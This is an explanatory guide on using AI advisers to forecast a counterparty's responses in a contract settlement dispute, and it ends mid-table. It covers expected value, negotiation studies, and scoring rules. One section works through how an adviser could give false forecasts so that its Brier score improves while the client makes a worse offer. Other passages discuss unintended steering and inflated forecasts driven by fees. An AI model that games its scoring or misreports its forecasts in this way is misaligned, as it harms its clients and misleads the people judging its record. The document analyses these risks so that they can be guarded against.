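Some users want help with persuasion instead of a forecast. The supplier might ask for the strongest possible letter urging the customer to pay $300,000. The letter should argue the supplier's side, and it would be foolish to tell the customer that the adviser expects a refusal or a counter-offer. The adviser can write the letter as long as it doesn't invent facts, and it doesn't have to change its forecast to do so.

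The supplier might also ask for a memo telling its own board that the customer will almost certainly settle, so that the board can cancel the trial budget. Here the board will rely on the forecast. Botas and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think a model can simply comply when someone preparing for a debate asks for arguments in favour of school uniforms. But if a doctor asks for a report supporting a patient's discharge because the symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk", a model that disagrees about the symptoms should say so.

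The task scores in the earlier table come only from requests where accuracy seemed important, so the higher figures show a real weakness. A model can avoid this weakness without refusing the task. In one example, a user asked for a sign that included an exaggerated health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the user's number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one.

The adviser should decide what to include by asking who will rely on the document.

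| Request | Who will read it | What the adviser should write |
|---|---|---|
| A letter urging the customer to pay | The customer | The supplier's best arguments, using true facts and leaving out the forecast |
| A memo recommending the $300,000 offer | The supplier's board | The case for the offer, with the 35% forecast and the reasons for it |
| "Make the best case that it's 80%" | The supplier | The argument, labelled as one-sided, followed by the 35% forecast |

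The adviser should make its forecast before writing any advocacy. Spamann's students argued first and predicted afterwards, and Spamann suggests that they might have been more neutral if they had studied the case before receiving a role. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) identifies a related risk that a model playing a legal role will selectively include or omit relevant facts. Such selectivity may be acceptable in a letter to an opponent, but it would distort a summary later used for forecasting. The adviser should keep its advocacy drafts out of the material it gives to a fresh copy of itself.

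A letter can still change the forecast if it tells the customer something new. Suppose it encloses signed delivery notes that the customer has never seen. The supplier is then considering a different move, and the adviser should make a new conditional forecast for an offer sent with the notes. If the letter only restates familiar arguments in better prose, the adviser could send it with this message:

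> Here is the letter. I wrote it to persuade the customer, so it leaves out the weaknesses in your case. The customer has already seen everything in it, and my forecast is still 35%.

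## Using the forecast to choose a move

The supplier now has a chance of acceptance for each price but still has to choose one. A 35% chance of $300,000 could be better or worse than a 60% chance of $240,000, depending on what the supplier gets if the customer doesn't accept. The supplier can compare the offers by their *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

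### What each offer is worth

Assume for now that the supplier makes one offer and goes to trial unless the customer accepts. Trial is worth $195,000 to the supplier, so

expected value = P(accept) × offer + (1 − P(accept)) × $195,000

| Offer | Adviser's forecast | Expected value | Expected value if the user's 80% were right | Chance of losing at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | 60% | $222,000 | $231,000 | 18% |
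| $300,000 | 35% | $231,750 | $279,000 | 29% |
| $380,000 | 10% | $213,500 | $343,000 | 41% |

A supplier who believes the 80% figure asks for $380,000, thinking the offer has an expected value of $343,000. Under the adviser's forecasts, its expected value is $213,500, which is $18,250 less than that of the best choice.

The supplier would have made the same mistake if it had believed a forecast of 20% at every price, because anyone who thinks the price makes no difference to the customer will ask for the highest one. The adviser should therefore question the flat forecast as well as the high one.

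### Which uncertainties would change the choice

Asking for $300,000 beats asking for $240,000 when

$195,000 + P(accept $300,000) × $105,000 > $222,000

which is true if the chance of acceptance exceeds about 26%. The supplier doesn't need to know whether the chance is 35% or 45%, because the best offer is the same. The adviser's range of 19% to 55% does include figures below 26%, but the risk is lopsided. If the true chance is 19%, asking for $300,000 costs the supplier about $7,000 compared with the lower offer. If it is 55%, the supplier gains about $31,000.

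The adviser can do the same calculation for the other estimates, changing one at a time.

| Estimate | Current figure | When the best offer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer accepts $240,000 | 60% | Above 82%, ask for $240,000 |
| Customer accepts $300,000 | 35% | Below 26%, ask for $240,000 |
| Customer accepts $380,000 | 10% | Above 20%, ask for $380,000 |
| Supplier wins at trial | 55% | Below 47%, ask for $240,000; above 70%, ask for $380,000 |

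The last row deserves the most attention because the 55% is the supplier's own estimate. In the survey of American lawyers, those representing civil plaintiffs overestimated their chances by an average of 13 percentage points. If the supplier has made an error of that size, its real chance is 42% and it should ask for $240,000.

The adviser could write:

> I'd ask for $300,000. That's worth about $232,000 to you on average, compared with $222,000 for the lower offer and $213,500 for the higher one. The choice depends heavily on your 55% chance of winning. If it's really below 47%, I'd ask for $240,000 instead. Could a lawyer who hasn't worked on the case check the 55% estimate?

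### Making more than one offer

The supplier may be able to ask for $300,000 and then drop to $240,000. If every customer willing to pay the higher price would also pay the lower one, the chances are 35% for the first offer, 25% for the second and 40% for a trial:

0.35 × $300,000 + 0.25 × $240,000 + 0.40 × $195,000 = $243,000

This is better than any single offer. Starting at $380,000 and coming down in two steps looks even better, at $251,000, so the supplier's instinct to open high has some merit.

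Both figures assume that the customer doesn't expect the reductions. If it guesses that $240,000 will follow and waits, the two-step plan is worth only $222,000, less than a single firm offer of $300,000. Each extra round also adds legal fees. The adviser should therefore forecast the customer's response to the whole sequence before recommending it.

### Risk and waiting

Choosing by expected value suits a supplier that can absorb a loss. This supplier would either gain $420,000 or lose $80,000 at trial, and losing might close a small company. Suppose it would accept as little as a guaranteed $120,000 to avoid the trial. With the trial valued at $120,000 instead of its expected value of $195,000, the low offer is worth $192,000 and the middle one $183,000, so the supplier should make the low offer of $240,000.

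The switch comes when the supplier values trial at about $156,000, or somewhat more if it also dislikes the uncertainty about the customer's answer. The adviser can't find the supplier's valuation in the case file, so it should ask, "What's the smallest certain payment you'd take instead of going to trial?"

The supplier might also wait for more information before naming a price, but this is worthwhile only if the information could change its offer. Suppose the supplier can first find out whether the insurer would contribute to a $300,000 payment. The adviser thinks there is a 55% chance that it would. The smaller sum might need less help from the insurer, so the adviser puts the chance that the smaller sum is accepted at 78% if the insurer would contribute to the $300,000 and 38% if it wouldn't. Weighted by the chance of each case, these average to the original 60%.

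- If the insurer would contribute, $300,000 is still the best offer.
- If it wouldn't, asking for $300,000 leads to trial, worth $195,000. Asking for $240,000 is worth $212,100.

The supplier therefore gains $17,100 from the news, but only in the 45% of cases where the insurer says no. On average the news is worth about $7,700, so the supplier should wait if the delay costs less than that. A fact that could only move the chance of accepting $300,000 to 30% or 40% isn't worth waiting for, since both are above 26%.

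### AI agents that knew what the other side wanted

Negotiators can understand the other side and still fail to benefit from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents bargain over a car. The agents had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each agent had private priorities. Each agent's result was scored on a scale from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal deal.

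In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities and instructions to use it for their own gain. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement using the model Qwen3-235B.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
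| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069, a gain too large to put down to luck. The seller's score fell slightly, but that could be chance. In a repeat of the test with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount and the seller again lost slightly. Telling only the buyer made little difference to the buyer's score with either model.

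The agents had understood the lists. By halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers were right about more than about 70% of the priorities they attributed to the seller. The agents went wrong in their offers, which often gave the other side what it wanted without getting anything important in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior ended with a price within $1,000 of what other sellers got.

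The researchers then made both agents write down a trade before each offer, naming what they would give and what they would ask for. This did not make the deals more efficient. Among informed agents using Qwen, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, though the increase could be due to chance.

Both models date from 2025, and each negotiated against a copy of itself, so current models may do better. The experiment is still a good reason for an adviser to calculate what each concession is worth. Suppose it learns that the customer wants the settlement kept confidential, which would cost the supplier nothing:

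- Adding the clause to the $300,000 offer raises the chance of acceptance from 35% to 45%, which is worth $10,500.
- Asking for $315,000 in return for the clause leaves the chance at 35%, which is worth $5,250.

On these figures the supplier should give the clause away. Demanding something in return for every concession would be as thoughtless as demanding nothing.

Cosentino and colleagues also found that the final price was much more closely related to the opening price than to how much either agent cared about price. A supplier that lets an AI agent negotiate should therefore work out the opening price beforehand.

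### When people edit the advice

Users often prefer to keep the final decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. Each person played three games with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each, and could use or ignore that help on every turn.

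| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser: recommends a move | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach: comments on the player's own plan | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate: makes the move without asking | 19% | +0.084 |

The other 21% wanted no help. Groups without AI had gained, on average, 53.7% of the most they could have earned. Only the delegate made a noticeable difference, and the evidence for it is modest because the p-value was 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help, and the groups without AI came from an earlier study.

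Players who asked for a recommended offer submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. When they edited it, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. The coach had less influence. Only 31% of players changed an offer after its comments, and players kept their first decision to accept or reject a trade 96% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that people filtered out much of the AI's skill, but their figures only partly support this. Accepted trades that began with the adviser's recommendation created almost as much value as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29). The difference was bigger for trades that people proposed without help, which created 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. The delegate's offers may have encouraged everyone to trade more boldly, or better players may have chosen to play without the delegate. Players also had only 60 seconds per turn and spent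 about ten of them waiting for the AI.

The supplier shouldn't let the adviser make its decisions in the lawsuit on this evidence. The gain was clearest for groups, and smaller and less certain for individuals. The supplier also knows things about its business that the adviser doesn't, and it has to live with the result. But the adviser can show how an edit would reduce the expected value. Changing $300,000 to $380,000, for example, lowers it by $18,250.

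### Expecting a fight

Acting on a forecast can make it come true. Suppose the adviser warns the supplier that the customer will be hostile, so the supplier's lawyer opens by alleging fraud. The customer's lawyer replies in kind, and the supplier concludes that the adviser was right.

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, produced this loop in a laboratory. Pairs of male students competed to react fastest to a signal, and took turns controlling a noise that they could set from 1 to 6 to distract the other player. Before they began, one player in each pair read a questionnaire that his opponent had supposedly filled in. The researchers had invented the answers, which described either a cruel, aggressive person or a kind, cooperative one.

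Of the 18 players who expected a hostile opponent, 11 mostly used the loud settings, compared with 5 of the 18 who expected a friendly one. Their opponents knew nothing about the questionnaire but responded in kind, with an average noise level of about 4.0 against players who expected hostility and 3.1 against the others. The players who had expected hostility then rated their opponents as more aggressive, apparently without allowing for the effect of their own behavior.

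The effect could also carry over to new partners. The researchers encouraged some opponents to see their noise settings as a sign of their personality. When these students later faced someone new, those whose first partner had expected hostility chose an average level of 4.3, compared with 2.7 for the rest. This was a small experiment with noise settings, but lawyers exchanging letters can also respond to hostility with hostility.

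Expecting a tough opponent can also make people give way. *From self-prediction to self-defeat* (Diekmann, Tenbrunsel and Galinsky, 2003) found that negotiators thought they would become more competitive against a very competitive opponent. In actual negotiations, people who expected such an opponent set less ambitious limits, made weaker counter-offers and settled for less. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Great expectations?* says people already tend to expect the worst from the other side. A supplier who hears that the finance director is "a tough negotiator" might go straight to $240,000 and never learn whether the director would have paid $300,000.

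The adviser can reduce both risks by forecasting what the customer will do instead of describing its character. It should make a separate conditional forecast for each way of opening:

> If your lawyer sends a neutral letter, there is a 15% chance that the customer threatens a counterclaim by 29 January. If the letter alleges fraud, the chance is 45%.

The supplier can then see that its own letter would create most of the danger. A single forecast of hostility would not show this, and it could also reward an adviser for steering users into fights that are easy to predict.

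### When the counterpart learns the forecast

A forecast can also change the counterpart's behaviour if they hear about it. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) tested this with 566 people who played borrowers in an investment game. An investor could keep 10 units of money or give them to the borrower, who then received 30 and could repay any amount. An algorithm used survey answers to predict whether each borrower would repay more than 10. Before learning what the algorithm had predicted about them, borrowers said how much they would repay under each possible prediction.

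| What the borrower knew | Average repayment |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 |
| Algorithm predicted more than 10, and the investor saw this | 13.45 |
| Algorithm predicted 10 or less, and the investor saw this but invested anyway | 9.13 |
| Algorithm predicted 10 or less, but the investor didn't see this | 10.45 |

Repayments moved towards the prediction, mainly when the prediction was wrong about the borrower. Borrowers whose survey answers suggested they were inclined to return favours repaid 13.73 on average without a prediction, but only 9.49 when the algorithm predicted a low repayment and the investor had seen that prediction. Predictions that matched a borrower's inclinations made no significant difference.

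Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers took the prediction as a guide to what others expected of them. When an investor ignored a bad prediction, borrowers could also excuse repaying less by telling themselves that the investor didn't expect much. When the bad prediction came from human experts instead, borrowers repaid 12.03, almost as much as with no prediction. They may have seen ignoring an expert as a greater act of trust. Bauer and Gill acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

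The study applies only partly to the settlement dispute. The customer normally never sees the adviser's forecast, so the forecast can influence the customer only through what the supplier does. The study becomes relevant if the supplier's lawyer writes, "Our AI gives only a 35% chance that you'll accept." The finance director could take that to mean that nobody expects the customer to accept.

Even then, the effect might be much smaller. The borrowers decided alone and only once, and each unit was worth ten cents. The director has $300,000 at stake and must persuade a board and an insurer. The experiment is a good reason to keep forecasts out of letters to the customer, but it can't show how much a leaked forecast would change the answer.

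### When the counterpart knows it is being predicted

People may behave differently just because they believe that an AI has predicted their choice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both.

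The boxes' contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking one. Even so, in the largest study, 42% to 45% of people gave up the extra dollar when they wrongly thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when a random process had filled the box.

In another study, people played five rounds and saw the result each time. The supposed AI made the same prediction in every round, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as people changed their choices.

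Nobody in these experiments was bargaining with the participants. The customer in a lawsuit has a stronger reason to change its behaviour, because it can hide the signs the adviser is looking for. In the law firm's records, companies that hadn't asked for an invoice breakdown accepted only 2 of 17 offers. Suppose a customer willing to pay $300,000 knows this and doesn't ask for a breakdown. The adviser's forecast of acceptance falls to 12%, the supplier probably asks for $240,000, and the customer saves $60,000.

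If enough companies did this, the request would no longer be useful evidence, and the adviser would have to return to the 25% base rate. The two lower offers would then be almost equal, at $222,000 for the $240,000 offer and $221,250 for the $300,000 offer. The adviser should give more weight to evidence that is hard to hide or fake, such as the insurer's written consent. It should also consider how the customer might act differently if the customer knew which signs the adviser uses.

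### Fairness to the counterpart

Working out what the other side will accept is an ordinary part of bargaining. By the supplier's odds, the two parties' walk-away values are $160,000 apart, and they have to divide that sum. Cosentino and colleagues told their informed agents to offer the other side just enough that it would accept, and to keep the rest. A company with its own lawyer can respond by refusing.

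The tactic is harder to defend when one side has much better help and the other doesn't know it. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company secretly gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5, and those with Opus got better results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the employees with the weaker agent didn't notice, so they had no reason to complain or look for better help.

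One side can use a capable AI without harming the other. In the chip game, players who made all their own offers earned 0.218 on average when others could use the delegate, compared with 0.179 in games without AI. That difference could be due to chance, and the players didn't know who was using AI. Chip trades can also benefit both players, whereas every extra dollar in the settlement price comes from the customer.

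Based on the supplier's odds, the customer should expect a trial to cost less than the $380,000 offer. A well-advised company might still accept the offer to avoid publicity, or because it rates the supplier's chances higher than the supplier does. But if the adviser expects acceptance because the customer has no lawyer and has mistaken the supplier's letter for a court order, it should tell the supplier that they would be exploiting a mistake. It also shouldn't write a letter that encourages the misunderstanding.

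It helps to ask how the counterpart would react if it learned why the user chose the move. A customer who saw the calculation behind the $300,000 offer would probably wish it had bargained harder, but it would have little reason to feel cheated, because on the same odds the offer costs it $55,000 less than a trial.

Suppose a landlord's AI adviser reads in a tenant's emails that her mother is being treated at the hospital across the road, and therefore forecasts a 95% chance that the tenant will accept a 20% rent increase. The forecast may be accurate, and the landlord may be free to ask for the increase. But the adviser would be using the mother's illness to set the rent, so it should leave that information out of its pricing advice.

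## Scoring forecasts against what happened

After 29 January the supplier will know whether the customer accepted $300,000, and anyone can then score the adviser's 35% forecast. A long record of scores shows more about the adviser's skill than a single score, which shows little. But forecasts about a counterpart are harder to score than weather forecasts, because the adviser can influence which offer goes out, many disputes never reach a trial, and old case files often contain hints of how the cases ended.

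### Why honesty gives the best expected score

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probability it believes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof. Suppose an event has a true probability of q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise the squared error is p². The expected loss is

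q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q. If the customer's true chance of accepting $300,000 is 35%:

- Reporting 35% has an expected loss of 0 + 0.2275 = 0.2275.
- Reporting 80% has an expected loss of 0.2025 + 0.2275 = 0.43.

Some measures that look just as sensible reward dishonesty. Suppose the law firm scored the size of the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. An adviser that believed 35% would expect a loss of 0.455 if it reported 35%, but only 0.35 if it reported 0%. It would do best by rounding every forecast below 50% down to zero.

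Profit is also a poor measure of forecasting. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a test in which six AI models traded with real money on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. Profit depends on the timing and size of each bet as well as on the forecast behind it. Similarly, a supplier can get a good settlement after a bad forecast if the customer happens to want the case closed before an audit.

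Proper scoring rules differ in how they penalize mistakes. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster that put 0% on something that then happened, while the worst possible Brier score is 1. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules as training rewards.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely acceptances from unlikely ones. That second ability is *discrimination*. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two within a Brier score:

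Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + calibration error − discrimination

Here ō is the share of all forecast events that happened. To find the other terms, the firm groups forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and ō. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Murphy called discrimination "resolution", a word that can also mean the recorded answer to a forecasting question.

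Suppose three advisers forecast the same 100 offers, of which companies accepted 40.

| Adviser | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% for every offer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Calibrated | 20% for 50 offers (10 accepted), 60% for the other 50 (30 accepted) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| Overconfident | 5% and 90% for the same two groups | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.256 |

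The overconfident adviser separates good prospects from bad ones as well as the calibrated one does, yet it scores worse than the cautious adviser, which forecasts 40% every time. The firm can correct much of the overconfidence by treating the adviser's 5% forecasts as 20% and its 90% forecasts as 60%, then checking the correction on later offers. This kind of correction can't fix the cautious adviser's forecasts, because they contain no information about which offers will succeed.

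Lee and colleagues used a simulated city to measure forecasting error more directly. They paused the simulation, asked 24 models what would happen, and ran it forward 1,000 times to estimate the true probability q. They scored each forecast p only on its squared error, (p − q)². On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, models with better discrimination had lower error (correlation −0.88). All 24 models overestimated rare events, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30% for events that happened about 1.5% of the time. The supplier can't rerun its lawsuit 1,000 times, so nobody can measure the true probability to compare with the adviser's 35% forecast.

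### How many outcomes it takes

If the customer turns down the $300,000 offer, that result hardly helps anyone decide between a 35% and a 50% forecast of acceptance. A refusal is only 1.3 times as likely when the true chance of acceptance is 35% as when it is 50% (0.65 / 0.50).

A longer record would help. Imagine many offers with a true acceptance rate of 35%, and compare an adviser that says 35% with one that always says 50%. The first adviser's squared error is lower by 0.1275 each time a company doesn't accept, and higher by 0.1725 each time one does. On average it leads by 0.15² = 0.0225 per offer. But the lead varies from offer to offer with a standard deviation of about 0.143, more than six times its average. The uncertainty in an average over n offers, called the standard error, is 0.143 / √n. The expected lead is two standard errors when

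n = (2 × 0.143 / 0.0225)² ≈ 160

Even with 160 offers, the better adviser has only about an even chance of leading by two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as more than luck. An 80% chance requires roughly 320 offers. In a similar calculation for AI forecasters competing against market prices, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting a lead of 0.02 with 80% probability takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

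The number depends heavily on how different the two forecasts are. The table applies the two-standard-error calculation to three rivals of a correct 35%.

| Rival forecast | Average lead of the 35% forecast | Resolved offers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, the user's estimate | 0.2025 | 18 |
| 50%, the fence-sitter's | 0.0225 | 160 |
| 25%, the base rate | 0.0100 | 360 |

A firm that sends 40 comparable offers a year could discover within months that its AI adviser forecasts 80% out of habit, but it would need nine years to show that raising the base rate from 25% to 35% in the adviser's forecasts had been worthwhile.

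These figures apply only if the outcomes are independent. If the adviser forecasts a single customer reply every day for twenty days, the firm has only one outcome to score all twenty forecasts against.

Advisers should also be compared on the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved prediction markets and compared each pair of models only on questions both had answered. Otherwise, an adviser given easy questions would look better than it was. For example, one that handled only $380,000 offers could score about 0.09 by forecasting 10% every time.

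### Offers that nobody made

The adviser forecasts replies to three offers, but the supplier sends only one, so the forecasts for the other two never resolve. If the supplier judges the adviser by its raw Brier score, the adviser has a stake in which offer the supplier sends.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Adviser's expected loss | Expected value to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | 60% | 0.2400 | $222,000 |
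| $300,000 | 35% | 0.2275 | $231,750 |
| $380,000 | 10% | 0.0900 | $213,500 |

The offer with the best score for the adviser is the worst one for the supplier. An adviser that cared only about its score could get the supplier to make that offer by giving two false forecasts. If it reported a 40% chance of acceptance for $240,000, 15% for $300,000 and an honest 10% for $380,000, the supplier would calculate expected values of $213,000, $210,750 and $213,500. The supplier would then ask for $380,000 and lose $18,250 on average compared with its best offer. The false forecasts wouldn't hurt the adviser's score, because the supplier wouldn't make either of those offers.

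The same problem can arise when the adviser recommends a move and then forecasts its result. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme example in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The best action could lead to any of several equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to end badly. If the Brier rule scores an expert's forecast for the action it recommends, the expert will prefer to recommend the bad action because its outcome is easy to predict.

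An adviser can steer its users without planning to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the ways such behaviour could develop. If law firms keep renewing the adviser with the lowest average score, they may select one whose clients tend to make hopeless offers.

Asking for a separate forecast for each move is still right, but that doesn't ensure that scoring rewards correct forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail to reward them even when a suitable condition makes a correct forecast possible.

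Subtracting a benchmark's score doesn't remove the bias either. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts, which serve as the benchmark, give developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. An expert who earns money by improving the forecasts thinks A's chance is 70% and B's forecast is correct. The expert can profit only if the manager hires A, and so has a reason to claim that B's chance is below 70%. The bias now favours the option where the expert can improve most on the benchmark, instead of the one that is easiest to predict.

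### Choosing at random, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues prove that forecasting honestly for every option can be the unique best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. They propose choosing an option at random and dividing the score by the probability of choosing that option. These probabilities need not be equal across options.

Suppose the supplier commits to making its preferred offer with a 90% chance and each of the others with a 5% chance. If it prefers $300,000, the adviser's expected loss is

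0.05 × (0.24 / 0.05) + 0.90 × (0.2275 / 0.90) + 0.05 × (0.09 / 0.05) = 0.5575

The selection chances cancel, so the total is the same whichever offer the supplier prefers, and the adviser gains nothing by steering. The two false forecasts would now raise the adviser's expected loss by 0.08, because each was wrong by 20 percentage points and both would count.

To get this benefit, the supplier must sometimes make an offer it thinks is worse, which costs it $1,400 on average with these chances. A single supplier might still refuse to let a random draw commit it to $380,000, and Hudson notes that people often can't bind themselves to take a sufficiently bad option.

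The scores also become erratic. If the draw selected $380,000 and the customer accepted, the adviser's squared error of 0.81 would become 16.2 after division by 0.05. About 64 weighted forecasts for the $300,000 offer would add that much on average. Cutting the chance of a bad offer to 1% would protect the supplier but raise the multiplier from 20 to 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which small selection chances make rewards highly variable and worst-case losses large.

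Random choice is more practical when every option is acceptable. *Replication Markets* (2020) suggests it for forecasts of whether scientific findings would hold up when repeated. Each study could have the same 5% chance of being repeated, and payoffs on the selected studies could be multiplied by 20. An insurer with thousands of claims could likewise choose at random between two opening offers it would be content to make. A supplier that would never ask for $380,000 should rule that price out before it consults the adviser, so that no forecast about that price can affect the choice.

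### Other ways to discourage steering

Hudson proposes scoring two advisers against each other. Each adviser's result is its own score minus the other's, counting only the forecasts for the offer actually made. An offer whose outcome is easy to forecast raises both scores equally, so neither adviser gains by steering the supplier towards it.

Suppose one adviser gives the false forecasts of 40%, 15% and 10%, the other gives the honest 60%, 35% and 10%, and the supplier averages them. The averages are 50%, 25% and 10%, which still make $300,000 the best offer, at $221,250. The dishonest adviser expects to lose to the honest one by 0.04.

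Hudson's main proofs assume that both advisers know the true probabilities, and the experiments used only a toy environment. Advisers have a strict incentive to be honest about the chosen offer but only a weak incentive to be honest about the other offers. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, and their scores would then be equal however wrong they were. The firm would therefore also need to keep the ordinary Brier score.

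A second adviser could also point out what the first left out. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company choosing between its old software and an update. The old software looks better when the adviser forecasts minor and major failures separately, but the update looks better when it combines them, because the combined forecast hides that most of the update's failures are major. No scoring rule can reliably make a single adviser disclose such distinctions for every way the company might decide. The paper proposes rewarding a second adviser for splitting a category in a way that changes the decision. For the supplier, the second adviser might separate counter-offers from refusals if a high price often leads to a generous counter-offer.

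Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying the expert a share of the client's result. An adviser that received 1% of whatever the supplier recovered, net of further trial costs, would have an incentive to get the supplier to ask for $300,000. But this arrangement can reward the adviser only for an accurate expected value, here $231,750, and not for the 35% estimate used to calculate it. The arrangement also assumes that money is the supplier's only concern, which is wrong if losing the trial could close the company.

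The firm should also check whether anyone profits when a forecast leads to action. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent that earns one reward for accuracy and another when its forecast wins approval. The approval rule that would be best for honest forecasts gives this agent a reason to exaggerate. The paper shows that a higher approval threshold can still lead to the right approvals, but the forecasts remain inflated. If the adviser's vendor earned a fee for each offer sent, a firm could use a higher threshold to make good decisions and still have a misleading forecast record, and it would be simpler to remove the fee.

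### Why trials make a biased record

Disputes that reach trial differ from those that settle, for reasons George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). This matters if a law firm judges the adviser by its forecasts of who wins at trial, which it might do because courts publish clear results.

In one model of litigation, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, with some error. When the claim is clearly strong or clearly weak, both sides reach similar estimates and settle to save the cost of a trial. When the claim is borderline, small errors can lead both sides to expect to win, so most trials come from these disputes. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial moves towards 50% as the estimates become more accurate, even if most of the original claims were strong. The rate can move towards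 a different value if one side has more to lose, such as a company that fears a defeat will encourage other claims.

The following invented figures show the effect on 1,000 disputes.

| Supplier's claim | Disputes | Chance of winning at trial | Tried | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 90% | 30 | 27 |
| Borderline | 200 | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| Weak | 200 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 66% | 120 | 68 (57%) |

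Suppliers would win 66% of these disputes if every one went to trial, but they win only 57% of the trials that take place. An adviser that used 57% as the base rate for all its users would be too pessimistic.

The selection also distorts the adviser's score. If the adviser correctly forecast 90%, 50% and 10% for the three kinds of claim, its expected Brier score would be 0.12 across all 1,000 disputes. Among the 120 trials it would be 0.20, because two-thirds of them involve the 50% claims.

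Real records can be more misleading than this example, because one side may know something the other doesn't. Some customers facing a strong claim might refuse to settle because they have a signed letter that the supplier has forgotten. If suppliers won only 20 of those 30 trials, the adviser's 90% forecast would look badly overconfident, even though it could have been right for the 600 strong claims as a group.

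The adviser should therefore keep forecasts of settlement separate from forecasts of trial results, and state that a trial forecast applies only if the case doesn't settle. The supplier's 55% chance of winning at trial can't be checked if the customer pays, but the forecast about the $300,000 offer can be checked whenever the supplier sends the offer.

How researchers label settlements matters too. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears claims such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. Its labelling guide counts settled and withdrawn claims as losses for the employee, so an employee who dropped a claim in return for £20,000 would count as having lost. That may suit a study of tribunal decisions, but an adviser trained on those labels to predict whether employers pay would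 learn from some wrongly labelled examples.

### When the answer leaks into the question

*Leakage* occurs when a forecaster sees information that wasn't available when the forecast was supposed to be made. It makes a test on past cases too easy. Court judgments carry a high risk of leakage because judges write them after deciding who won, and may select and describe the facts to explain that result.

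Watson and colleagues measured the effect on 33,158 claims from 13,253 tribunal judgments. A language model had summarised the facts of each case, instructed to leave out the outcome. The researchers used these summaries and short descriptions of the claims to predict whether the employee won, lost or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence. They trained their models on 32,030 claims and tested them on 1,128 that an expert had labelled.

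Human annotators found signs of the outcome in 26% of the test claims, despite the instructions. All but one of the main trained models did better on those claims than on the rest.

The researchers then examined a simple model that used 5,000 three-word phrases. Another AI model marked 200 of them (4%), including "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the result. The table reports macro-F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms and weights the three outcomes equally.

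| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all phrases | 62.27 |
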